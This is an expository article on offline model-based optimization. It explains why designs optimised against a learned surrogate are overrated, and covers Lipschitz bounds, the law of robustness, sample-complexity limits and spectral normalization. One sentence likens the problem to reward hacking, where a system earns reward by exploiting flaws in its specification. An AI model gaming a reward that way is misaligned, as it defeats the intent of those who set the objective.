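# Smoothness and local-robustness regularization of learned objective models

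## What goes wrong when a design is optimised against a learned model?

Offline model-based optimization searches for a good design using only a fixed record of past designs and their scores. The design might be a protein, an alloy, a stretch of DNA or the body of a robot. Engineers and scientists use it when new measurements are too expensive or too dangerous to repeat hundreds of times. They fit a model to the record, find the design with the highest predicted score, and make it. The model often overestimates that design's score. Smoothness and local-robustness regularization is a family of remedies that train the model so that its predictions change only a little when the design or the model's own parameters change a little.

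The surrogate is the fitted model, and the true objective is the real quantity it stands in for, which nobody can query during the search. The oracle provides the final score after the search, and may be a measurement, a simulator or, in many experiments, another trained model. A false peak is a place where the surrogate has a high maximum but the true objective does not.

### A robot body from start to finish

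*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) provides the benchmark tasks that most work in this field now uses. One of them, Ant Morphology, is to design the body of a simulated four-legged robot so that it runs as fast as possible. Sixty numbers describe each body, giving the size, orientation and position of its limbs. *Design-Bench* collects 25,009 bodies with their scores and withholds the best 40 per cent, so that an optimiser sees only the weaker ones and has room to improve on them.

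The plain method has two steps, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, set out in their standard form. First, fit a neural network f̂ with weights θ to the n visible pairs of design xᵢ and score yᵢ, by making the average squared error as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ (f̂(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Then freeze the weights and adjust the design instead. Gradient ascent moves the sixty numbers, again and again, in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

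xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇ₓ f̂(xₜ; θ)

Here η is the step size. Trabucco and colleagues started from the 128 best visible bodies and took 200 steps from each. The physics simulator scored the results only after these steps were complete.

On a scale where 0 is the worst body in the full collection and 1 the best, the best visible body scores 0.565. After 200 steps of optimisation against the surrogate, the best of the 128 optimised bodies scored 0.293, averaged over eight runs, and the median one 0.134. The optimisation made the designs worse on the true objective, and an engineer would have done better to keep the best visible body. Optimising the average of five separately trained surrogates raised the best score to 0.445, and optimising the lowest of the five predictions raised it to 0.479, but both are still below the score of the best visible body.

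This does not happen on every task. On four of the eight tasks in the benchmark, plain gradient ascent beats the best visible design, in one case by a wide margin. Kumar and Geng (2021), in *Designs from data*, explain how. Suppose the true objective is a sum of separate parts, as in f(x, y) = −x² − y². The data may contain a design with a good x and another with a good y, but none with both. A surrogate that has learned this structure can combine the two, though it could not if all the data lay along a line parallel to one axis. These gains come from designs outside the data, so a rule that kept the search close to known designs would remove much of the benefit along with the risk.

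### Why the search finds overestimates

A learned surrogate can be written as the true objective plus an error, f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). Gradient ascent on f̂ cannot distinguish a slope in f from a slope in e, so it follows the error wherever e rises more steeply than f falls, even though the true objective is getting worse. This matters little near the training data, where training has kept e small, but further away there is no data to constrain e. In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attribute the surrogate's erratic predictions to this lack of data, because without it the training process has no mechanism for avoiding weights at which a small change may greatly alter the prediction.

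A surrogate need not be biased for the search to overrate its choice. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, put a number on the effect of selection alone. Take N candidate designs and suppose that the surrogate's error on each has mean zero and scale s, in the sense that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Pick the candidate with the highest prediction. The expected overestimate at that candidate is then at most

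2s √(ln N)

The candidate with the highest prediction tends to have a large positive error. With s = 0.1 and a million candidates, the bound is about 0.74. If true scores run from 0 to 1, a surrogate that is typically off by 0.1 may therefore overestimate its top-ranked candidate by most of the scale.

That figure is a slightly loose upper bound. A tighter form of the same theorem, s√(2 ln(N + 1)), gives 0.53. Ma and Zhao also prove a lower bound for the case where all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. For the same numbers, it is about 0.30. In that case the surrogate chooses the candidate with the largest error, and the expected overestimate is three to five times the typical error. Where true scores differ widely, the choice depends more on those scores, and the overestimate can be much smaller. The upper bound also grows slowly with the number of candidates.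 Going from a thousand to a million raises it by a factor of only 1.4. Auction theorists have long known this overestimation as the winner's curse, and decision analysts as the optimizer's curse.

Two of the theorem's conditions fit gradient ascent poorly. The first is that the search picks from a list of N candidates, whereas ascent moves through a continuous space. The upper bound holds however the errors depend on one another, but N overstates the number of separate chances of a large error when the errors are correlated. A million near-identical designs with near-identical errors provide far fewer than a million such chances, and Ma and Zhao note that a measure of this effective number then replaces ln N. Smoothing might therefore help, because an error e that changes slowly from design to design leaves fewer distinct errors for the search to exploit. But e is the difference between the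 surrogate and the true objective, so smoothing the surrogate makes e smooth only if the true objective is also smooth.

The bound's other condition is that errors have mean zero. A surrogate may overestimate the objective throughout regions without data, in which case the bound does not apply there.

A surrogate that is accurate on average can still choose a bad design, because a search uses the surrogate at its highest point and average accuracy is a poor guide to the error at any one point. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which half the candidates are truly worth 1 and the other half 0. The surrogate scores every candidate correctly except one worthless one, to which it gives 1.1. With 10,000 candidates, its R², the usual measure of how much of the variation in scores a model accounts for, is 0.9995, yet its top choice is worthless. The example is artificial, but the same weakness appears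 in their experiments with real design tasks, where the rank correlation between R² and the loss from trusting the surrogate's choice fell as low as 0.33 under one set of conditions.

Kim and colleagues call the whole phenomenon objective hacking, by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward specification.

### Adversarial examples and the hope behind smoothing

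Researchers studying image classifiers had earlier found a problem closely related to the false peak, the adversarial example. This is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered one. The usual way to make one is to hold the network's weights fixed and follow the gradient with respect to the pixels, which is the same operation as gradient ascent on a design. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) relies on this similarity. It attributes the overrated designs to the highly non-smooth nature of neural networks and adopts a remedy from work on classifiers, which is to train the network so that small changes to the input have small effects.

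The hope is easy to state. A function that cannot change quickly cannot hold a narrow false peak near the data. The Lipschitz constant makes "quickly" exact. For a function g it is the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

or, in words, the largest change in output per unit of distance between two inputs. Suppose a surrogate has L = 2 and predicts the score of some measured design correctly. A false peak that stands 0.5 above that score must then lie at least 0.25 away from the design, because the surrogate cannot climb any faster. Halve L and the distance doubles.

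The analogy with images is imperfect in two ways that affect how much smoothness regularization can be expected to help. An attack on a classifier stays within a tiny distance of a real image, whereas a design search may take hundreds of steps and end far from the data, and over that distance even a gentle slope can add up to a large overestimate. The correct label for an attacked image is also known to stay the same, while a design's score is supposed to change. A method that limits all change in the prediction therefore limits real improvements as well as false ones, and only experiments can show whether it limits the false ones more. Some remedies do not rely on smoothness. The best known is conservative training, which lowers the surrogate's predictions at designs outside the data.

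### Stability in the design and stability in the weights

A surrogate f̂(x; θ) has two arguments, and a method can make it stable in either of them. Input smoothness means that small changes to the design change the prediction little:

|f̂(x + δ; θ) − f̂(x; θ)| is small whenever ‖δ‖ is small

Weight robustness means that small changes to the model's parameters change the prediction little:

|f̂(x; θ + γ) − f̂(x; θ)| is small whenever ‖γ‖ is small

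A surrogate can be smooth in its input without being robust to changes in its weights, and vice versa. The simplest example is a linear model, f̂(x; θ) = θ·x. Moving the design by δ changes the prediction by θ·δ, so the model's Lipschitz constant in x is the length of θ. Moving the weights by γ changes the prediction by γ·x, which does not depend on θ. Halving every weight therefore halves the Lipschitz constant but leaves the model just as sensitive to a weight change of a given size. In a deep network the two properties are related, but improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

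A limit on the surrogate's Lipschitz constant directly restricts how steep the surface that gradient ascent climbs can be. The case for weight robustness is less direct. If the predictions made unreliable by the gap in the data are the ones that a slight change of weights would overturn, then a surrogate without such predictions should be harder to exploit. RoMA works on both the inputs and the weights, while BOSS, by Dao and colleagues, and its successor IGNITE penalise sensitivity to the weights.

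Robustness to weight changes can mean that the training loss stays stable or that the predictions do. Earlier work on image classifiers concentrated on the loss. In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue for making the predictions robust instead, because the search maximises the surrogate's predictions and does not use the loss. They measure surrogate sharpness, the largest change in the surrogate's average prediction that a weight change of bounded size can cause.

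### How Design-Bench keeps score

Almost every measured gain in this literature comes from Design-Bench. In this benchmark, an optimiser receives the visible data but may not query the oracle, even to tune its settings. It then proposes 128 designs, which the oracle scores. The 100th percentile score is the best of the 128, and the 50th percentile score is the median. The best score is useful to a laboratory that can test all 128 designs and keep the winner, while the median shows how well a typical design performs. The two can differ greatly. On the D'Kitty task, which concerns another four-legged robot, plain gradient ascent has a best score of 0.874 and a median of 0.509.

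Because raw scores differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, Trabucco and colleagues report

(y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

where y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest scores in the full collection, including the part that the optimiser never sees. A score of 1 therefore equals the best design on record, withheld designs included, and a score above 1 beats it. The best visible design usually sits well below 1.

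| Task | What the design is | Oracle | Best visible design | Plain gradient ascent, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | lookup table | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence of 10 letters | lookup table | 0.467 | 0.657 |
| ChEMBL | molecule, as a string of 31 symbols | trained model | 0.605 | 0.307 |
| NAS | layout of an image-classifying network | training and testing the network | 0.436 | 0.433 |
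| Superconductor | chemical formula, as 86 numbers | trained model | 0.400 | 0.518 |
| Ant Morphology | robot body, 60 numbers | simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | robot body, 56 numbers | simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Hopper Controller | 5,126 weights of a robot's controller | simulator | 1.0 | 1.035 |

Some of the oracles are more trustworthy than others. For the two DNA tasks, the score is how strongly a sequence binds to a particular protein, and the table holds a value for every possible sequence. (There are 65,536 possible sequences of eight letters from a four-letter alphabet, though the benchmark's paper gives 65,792.) The simulators also compute a true objective, if the objective is taken to be the behaviour of a simulated robot.

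For Superconductor and ChEMBL, nobody can synthesise a new material each time an algorithm proposes one, so the oracle is a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, fitted to the full collection. On held-out data, its ranking has a correlation of about 0.92 with the real one for superconductors, but only 0.71 for the molecules. A random forest's prediction is an average of scores in its training data, so no design can score above 1 on these tasks, however good it would prove in a laboratory. A high score means that two models trained on overlapping data both predict that a design is good, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark less realistic, but accept it to keep the benchmark practical.

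Scores from different versions of the benchmark cannot be compared directly. Yu and colleagues used an older version with six tasks and assigned 1.0 to the best design visible to the optimiser, so a score above 1 in their paper means only that a design beat the data the optimiser saw. The datasets also changed. In the older version, the best visible Ant body had a raw score of 108.5, and plain gradient ascent reached 399.9. In the 2022 version, the best raw score from the same method on the task of the same name was about −100. Trabucco and colleagues attribute such differences from earlier papers to how they standardised the datasets, and add that gradient ascent is sensitive to input scaling and the number of steps.

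## What does a limit on the model's slope guarantee away from the data?

A limit on the surrogate's slope bounds its error at every design, but the bound loosens with distance from the data. Let x be a candidate design, xᵢ the nearest measured design and d the distance between them. Suppose that the surrogate f̂ has Lipschitz constant K, that the true objective f has Lipschitz constant L, and that the surrogate's error at xᵢ is at most e. The error at x then splits into three parts:

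f̂(x) − f(x) = [f̂(x) − f̂(xᵢ)] + [f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)] + [f(xᵢ) − f(x)]

The first bracket is at most Kd in size, the second at most e and the third at most Ld. Adding them gives the distance bound:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ e + (K + L)d

Training can change K and e but not L, which is a property of the true objective. Even if the surrogate is completely flat (K = 0), its error may grow at rate L with distance from the data.

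Suppose three designs on a line, at x = 0, 1 and 2, have measured scores of 0, 1 and 1.5. Let K = L = 1, and let the surrogate fit all three scores exactly, so that e = 0. The design at x = 3 is one unit from the nearest measurement, so its true score may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. The surrogate has the same slope limit, so its prediction may also lie anywhere in that range. If it predicts 2.5 and the true score is 0.5, it overestimates by 2, which is exactly (K + L)d. A designer who chose x = 3 because of that prediction would get a score 1 point below the best one measured.

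The guarantee is tighter between measurements. At x = 1.5, the neighbours on both sides confine the true score to between 1 and 1.5, so an equally smooth surrogate can overestimate it by at most 0.5, half of what the distance bound allows. A search that moves beyond the range of the data loses this tighter guarantee because it has neighbours on only one side.

Small changes also add up to a large distance when a design has many parameters. Changing each of the sixty numbers that describe an Ant Morphology body by 0.1 moves the design by 0.1 × √60, or about 0.77. With K = L = 1, the permitted error is then about 1.5, which guarantees nothing about scores that run from 0 to 1.

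Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, prove a similar distance bound for rankings. They bound the probability that a surrogate ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one, and the bound includes a Lipschitz constant multiplied by the average distance from the nearly optimal designs to the data. They conclude that offline optimisation is unreliable when the best designs lie far from the data. An upper bound alone cannot establish this, since the actual error might be far below it, but they also ran an experiment on the Branin function, a standard test function of two variables with three equally good optima. They trained surrogates on the worst 60 per cent of designs, and the ranking error rose with distance from the data for all three training methods. If anything, the surrogate trained on squared error was too smooth, since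 it flattened the landscape and missed one of the high regions altogether.

### Why smoothness alone never justifies a new design

Suppose a designer knows the Lipschitz constant L of the true objective and nothing else about it. Each measured design xᵢ, with score yᵢ, then places a cone beneath the objective, since f cannot fall away from yᵢ faster than L. The highest lower bound that the data support is the upper edge of all these cones:

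ℓ(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖)

Smoothness alone cannot give a better lower bound than ℓ, because ℓ passes through every measured score and has Lipschitz constant L, so it might be the true objective. Each cone is highest at its tip, which is a measured design, so ℓ peaks at the best design in the data. In the example, ℓ is 1.5 at x = 2 and 0.5 at x = 3. The highest guaranteed score therefore comes from remaking the best measured design, which requires no surrogate. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) call it trivial to compete with the best sample for this reason, and measure success against the global optimum.

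The data also give an upper bound, u(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖). The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between ℓ and u. It is less cautious than ℓ, but it never exceeds the best measured score either. At any x, let xᵢ be the design whose cone sets ℓ(x), so that ℓ(x) = yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖. Since u(x) is at most yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖, the average of the two is at most yᵢ. In the example, the halfway prediction stays at 1.5 for every x beyond 2. Maximising u would be even worse, because u keeps rising with distance from the data (it is 9.5 at x = 10), and the search would move as far away as the design space allows.

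Any surrogate that predicts an improvement must therefore rely on a further assumption, such as one about the structure of the objective. In Kumar and Geng's example, f(x, y) = −x² − y², suppose the designer knows only that the score is a function of x plus a function of y. If the measured scores are −1 at (0, 1), −1 at (1, 0) and −2 at (1, 1), then the score at (0, 0) must be −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. This is a guaranteed improvement on all three measurements, without any limit on the slope.

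The other kind comes from how the network extrapolates. The usual surrogate on Design-Bench, which Lyu and colleagues also use, has two layers of 2,048 ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so its prediction eventually has a constant slope along any straight line out of the data. Continuing the last segment of the three-point example gives a prediction of 2 at x = 3, which is a good guess if the trend holds. A slope limit can make the continuation less steep, but it provides no evidence that the trend does or doesn't hold.

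In many dimensions, the optimum of a smooth objective can also be extremely hard to find. *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (2019) uses a function that is zero everywhere except in one small ball, where it dips with a slope of 1. Negating the function turns the dip into a peak. If the ball has radius 0.5, the peak is 0.5 high, but in sixty dimensions the ball fills less than a billionth of a billionth of the unit ball. Twenty-five thousand random designs would almost certainly all score zero. The paper proves that finding such an optimum takes time exponential in the dimension, even for an algorithm that can evaluate the function at any point.

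### The slope that the data require

Since the distance bound shrinks with K, a very small K looks attractive. But a surrogate that passes through all the data must be at least as steep as the steepest pair of measurements:

K ≥ max over i ≠ j of |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

In the three-point example the steepest pair is the first two designs, with a slope of 1, so K = 1 was already the smallest value compatible with a perfect fit. Whatever method imposes a lower limit, the surrogate must then miss some of the scores. For any pair, its error on at least one of the two is no less than

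½ (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − K‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)

With K = 0.5 this comes to 0.25. A surrogate that predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 achieves it, with an error of 0.25 at each design. The distance bound changes from 2d to 0.25 + 1.5d, which is looser within half a unit of the data and tighter beyond that. Smoothing past the point of perfect fit therefore gives up accuracy near the known designs for a tighter guarantee further out.

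Losing fit to the steepest pair can help or hurt, depending on why the pair is steep. If two designs are 0.01 apart and their measured scores differ by 0.1, fitting both exactly requires a slope of at least 10. A surrogate that smooths over this difference is closer to the truth if the difference is measurement noise, but it misses a real change if the objective is that steep. With noise-free scores, the steepest pair also gives a lower bound on L, the maximum slope of the true objective. The data can't give an upper bound, because the objective may be steeper somewhere nobody has measured, so the L in the distance bound is always an assumption.

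### The law of robustness

The size of the network can also force it to be steep. In Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, the question is how many parameters a model needs if it is to fit noisy data and stay smooth. Let n be the number of data points, d the number of input dimensions (no longer a distance) and p the number of parameters. Their theorem has three main conditions:

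- The model's output depends smoothly on its p parameters, and no parameter is larger than a polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs are independent draws from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a modest Lipschitz constant is close to its average value at nearly every input. High-dimensional normal distributions have it, as do uniform distributions on spheres.
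- The scores contain noise of variance σ² > 0.

Then, with high probability, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ c (ε/σ) √(nd/p)

where Lip(f) is the model's Lipschitz constant and c stands for constants and logarithmic factors. A training error below σ² means that the model has fitted some of the noise. With only as many parameters as data points, its slope must be of order √d. To keep the slope constant, it needs about nd parameters, d times as many.

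The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the scores are random, each +1 or −1. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant Λ varies so little over typical inputs that its chance of matching all n scores is at most about exp(−nd/Λ²). The chance that some function in a family of N matches them all is at most N times that bound. A model with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like a family of size exp(p), so some member can fit the data only if p is at least about nd/Λ². Rearranging gives the square root in the theorem.

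Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly tight. When the inputs are well separated, one can place a smooth bump of the right height on each data point and add up the bumps. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, fits every score and keeps the slope bounded. Despite its perfect fit and small Lipschitz constant, the resulting model would be useless for design, because it predicts zero at any design more than one unit from all the data.

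The law places only a weak constraint on Design-Bench surrogates. The standard surrogate for Ant Morphology has about 4.3 million parameters. Even if it trained on all 25,009 bodies, nd would be about 1.5 million and √(nd/p) about 0.6. Because of the law's hidden constants, this compares only magnitudes, but it gives no sign that surrogates of this size are too small to be smooth. The law's conditions also may not hold, since past designs are seldom independent draws from a well-behaved distribution, and the theorem does not apply where scores contain no noise.

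Without isoperimetry, the guarantee is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a lower bound of order √(n/p), which lacks the factor √d and would be below 0.1 for the Ant surrogate. The same paper proves that no network of any size can interpolate smoothly once the number of data points grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, but no design dataset with sixty dimensions comes near that size. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that, for functions with moderate slopes in high dimensions, isoperimetry makes a chance fit far less probable than Hoeffding's general-purpose inequality can show.

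Evidence from trained networks is suggestive at best. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Accuracy under attack rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters, depending on how many dimensions the images effectively occupy, whereas the old rule of one parameter per data point predicts tens of thousands.

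Two of the paper's remarks about the law matter more for surrogates than the parameter count does. First, a designer can avoid the law's constraint by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, which gives up only the fitting of noise. Second, the law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, and a model can fit the data while its average squared slope over the input distribution is exponentially small. Keeping the average slope low during training would therefore not rule out a few steep places, which gradient ascent is designed to find and climb.

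### Objectives that can be learned and optimised, but not from samples

A line of theory beginning with Balkanski and colleagues shows that an objective cannot in general be optimised safely from data, even if it has a single peak and gentle slopes. In the problem they call optimization from samples, an algorithm receives a number of random samples that is polynomial in the size of the problem, each with its exact score, and must return a solution close to the global optimum. It may use any method and unlimited computing time.

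The first example was coverage functions, which give the total weight of the items that a chosen collection of sets covers. An algorithm that can query such a function can find a collection of a given size whose value is within a constant factor of the best, and a learner can predict the function's values accurately from samples. Yet no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution they come from.

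The result closest to smooth surrogates is a theorem in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017), which *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews. It concerns a class of convex functions on the n-dimensional unit cube, with values between 0 and 1. Convex functions have no local optima to trap a search, and an algorithm with access to a function in this class can minimise it efficiently. The class is also PAC-learnable, so a learner with enough random samples can predict new samples from the same distribution with small average error. But no algorithm using polynomially many samples can guarantee a value closer to the minimum than ½ minus an amount that vanishes as n grows. Optimisation from samples remains impossible even if the functions must also be Lipschitz and strongly convex, meaning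 that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

The theorem covers every procedure that turns samples into a design, including one that fits a surrogate with any smoothness penalty whatever.

A simpler relative shows how a function can be learnable and still conceal its optimum. Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, consider functions of subsets of n elements. Hidden among the elements are √n "good" ones. As long as a subset S lacks at least one good element, its value is

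½ + |S| / 2n

where |S| is the size of the subset. If S contains every good element, the value drops to the number of other elements in S divided by 2n. The minimum is 0, at the set made up of exactly the good elements.

Suppose n is 10,000, so 100 elements are good, and each random subset includes each element with probability one half. The chance that a subset contains all the good elements is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. In practice every sample obeys the first formula, and a surrogate that learns this formula is also right on essentially all new samples. The surrogate's minimum is the empty set, with value ½. No other method could do better, because the samples contain no information about which elements are good.

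Samples from another distribution might reveal which elements are good, for instance if they included very large subsets. The general version of the proof prevents this by using a third group, the masking elements. If a subset contains a masking element, its value does not depend on which of its other elements are good. Small subsets do not reveal the difference between good and bad elements, and large ones nearly always include a masking element. So for any distribution, many ways of dividing up the elements produce the same samples but have very different minima.

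The convex theorem rules out abrupt changes in value as the explanation for why samples fail to locate the minimum, although in the simple version the value does fall by about ½ when the last good element joins the set. The theorem's construction differs in detail, but according to Qian and colleagues the principle is similar: the minimum depends on how the dimensions divide into groups, and samples give enough information about this division to predict almost every value, but not enough to locate the minimum.

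These worst-case theorems prove that some functions in a class make every method fail as the dimension grows. They don't establish how often the objective for a real protein or robot resembles such a function. Balkanski and Singer find classes of convex functions, paired with suitable distributions, for which polynomially many samples are enough. Additive functions, whose value is a sum of separate contributions, are another tractable case, as the worked example with −x² − y² suggests.

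### Accuracy along the search path

Average accuracy is not enough in these examples because the search moves into regions without samples. Balkanski and colleagues had shown that near-perfect accuracy everywhere is enough for some problems, but no realistic dataset provides that. Qian and colleagues propose an intermediate condition, algorithm-dependent learnability, which requires the surrogate to be accurate at every point the search algorithm visits when it runs on the surrogate. The values must be accurate for a search that compares them, such as greedy selection, and the gradients must be accurate for gradient methods, because they alone determine where the search goes next.

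Their theorem for gradients concerns a convex objective over a region of diameter D, where the true gradient is never longer than G. Suppose that the surrogate's gradient differs from the true one by at most ζ at each of the T points visited. With a suitable step size, the average of those points then has a true value within

(G + ζ)D / √T + ζD

of the minimum. The proof follows the textbook analysis of gradient descent, and using the wrong gradient adds at most ζD. With D = G = 1, ζ = 0.1 and 200 steps, the guarantee is about 0.18. More steps can reduce the first term but not the second, so the guarantee never falls below 0.1.

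The theorem does not contradict the impossibility results, because it assumes accuracy exactly where they show that samples may not provide it. A designer also cannot check that assumption, because the search path depends on the surrogate and the true gradients along it are unknown. Qian and colleagues then build a practical method that trains on artificial search paths, and describe its connection to the theorem as "motivational rather than a formal implication".

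A limit on the surrogate's slope does not guarantee the missing accuracy. If the surrogate's gradient is no longer than K and the true gradient no longer than L, the two can still point in opposite directions and differ by as much as K + L, the same sum as in the distance bound. With ζ = K + L, the theorem gives an error bound larger than LD, which is uninformative because the objective at every point in the region is already within LD of its minimum.

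Smoothing can still make the gradients far more accurate, with almost no loss of fit, by removing small, rapid ripples. Adding the ripple 0.01 sin(100x) to an accurate surrogate changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 1, enough to reverse the search direction. Smoothing does not correct a broad, gentle slope in the wrong direction, because that slope satisfies the same limit on steepness as a correct one.

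## How is a slope limit imposed on a neural network?

A designer can limit a neural network's slope by limiting how much each layer stretches distances. The slope can't be set directly, because it depends on all the weights together and varies from one input to another. The best-known method for limiting the stretch of every layer is spectral normalization. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilize the training of the discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from those produced by a second network.

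### Spectral normalization step by step

Each layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation such as ReLU. Take two inputs and follow the difference between them through the layer. The constant vector cancels out. ReLU cannot enlarge the difference, because its own slope is never more than 1. Only the matrix can, and the most it can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, also known as its spectral norm:

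σ(W) = max over h ≠ 0 of ‖Wh‖ / ‖h‖

If W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, σ(W) is 3. When layers follow one another, their maximum stretches multiply, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network with m layers:

Lip(f̂) ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₘ)

Suppose a surrogate has three layers with norms 3, 2 and 4. A change of 0.1 in the design can grow to at most 0.3 after the first layer, 0.6 after the second and 2.4 after the third. The slope is therefore at most 3 × 2 × 4 = 24.

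Spectral normalization replaces each matrix W by W/σ(W). Every layer then has norm 1, so the product of the norms is also 1. To allow a slope of up to K, the designer multiplies the network's output by K. The division happens at every training step, so the network has to fit the data with the normalized matrices. Dividing only once, after training, would be pointless. In a ReLU network without constant vectors, it would make every prediction 24 times smaller, and the same input would still have the highest prediction.

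Computing σ(W) exactly at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. Starting from a random vector u, they repeat

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

and take uᵀWv as the estimate. Each round pulls the vectors towards the direction that W stretches most. For the matrix that triples the first coordinate, starting from equal coordinates, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. Because the weights change little between training steps, Miyato and colleagues keep u from the previous step and run only one round each time.

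The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so the normalised matrices have norms slightly above 1. In Miyato and colleagues' seven-layer discriminator, these norms stayed mostly between 1 and 1.05. Seven layers at 1.05 give a slope bound of about 1.4 instead of 1. The difference hardly matters for image generation, but it matters to anyone who relies on the exact bound.

The effect of a slope limit K also depends on the units of the inputs and scores. For example, a limit of 1 lets the score change 100 times as much per metre of a robot's limb length if that length is entered in centimetres rather than metres. Choosing K therefore includes choosing how to scale the inputs and scores.

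### Why the real slope can be far below the bound

The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most arrives at the next layer as the direction that this layer stretches most, and if no ReLU blocks it on the way. Here is a three-layer network with norms 3, 2 and 4 in which that does not happen:

- Layer 1 multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5.
- Layer 2 multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 2.
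- Layer 3 ignores the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 4.

Only the second coordinate reaches the output, and the layers scale it by 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4. The network's true Lipschitz constant is therefore 4, well below the bound of 24 given by the product of the layers' spectral norms. Spectral normalization reduces the bound to 1 and the true constant to 4/24, or one sixth.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves that some of this loss is unavoidable. A network must be linear if its slope equals 1 almost everywhere, its layers all have norm at most 1, and its activation acts on each unit separately and never decreases, as ReLU does. The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so if it ends with length 1, it cannot have lost any length on the way. A ReLU that outputs zero removes part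 of the gradient, so every ReLU that affects the output must always be active. Such a ReLU returns its input unchanged, so the network is linear.

The absolute value function is the simplest function that a ReLU network can no longer represent at full slope when each layer's norm is limited to 1. A ReLU network normally builds |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and the last layer, which adds the two parts, also has norm √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 leaves ½|x|, which has half the permitted slope. This limitation matters for design surrogates because they have to represent peaks, and −|x| is the simplest peak.

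Anil and colleagues measured how much of an allowed slope different networks use. They limited each network's slope to 1 and trained it to make its average output on real images of handwritten digits differ as much as possible from its average output on generated ones. A network that uses more of the allowed slope achieves a larger difference. The best network in the comparison reached 2.31, while the ReLU network with spectral normalization reached 0.95, about 40 per cent as much.

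Two changes account for the improvement. One replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which preserves the gradient's length by sorting the outputs of small groups of units instead of setting some to zero. With spectral normalization, GroupSort raised the result from 0.95 to as much as 1.70. The other change replaces spectral normalization, which caps only the largest singular value, with a method that sets all of them to 1. Spectral normalization also allows every singular value to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens in practice. With ReLU, setting them all to 1 raised the result from 0.95 to 1.40.

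The gap between the permitted and actual slope is smaller on some tasks. A digit classifier with ReLU, all singular values equal and a permitted slope of 10 had an actual slope closer to 8 on its training data. But tighter limits also kept more units permanently active, up to about 10 per cent of them, and those units contributed only a linear map.

A designer can compensate by raising K. With K = 2, the normalised network above represents |x| exactly. But this weakens the guarantee, because the distance bound uses the proven slope limit, not the actual slope. A surrogate with an actual slope of 1 and a proven limit of 2 gets only the guarantee for 2.

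### Orthonormal layers

Setting every singular value to 1 makes a layer orthonormal, which for a matrix with at least as many rows as columns means

WᵀW = I

Such a layer preserves the length of every vector. Anil and colleagues compute the nearest orthonormal matrix with an old numerical method, Björck orthonormalization, whose simplest form repeats

W ← (3/2) W − (1/2) W WᵀW

Each repetition turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Spectral normalization would leave it at half the largest value. About 15 repetitions are usually enough, but each one multiplies whole matrices, which takes a lot of computation in wide layers. Anil and colleagues therefore use two or three repetitions during training and 15 or more at the end. As with spectral normalization, the finished network's slope stays within the limit everywhere, including at designs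 far from any data.

A cheaper version adds ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss. This only encourages orthonormality, so it does not guarantee any particular slope.

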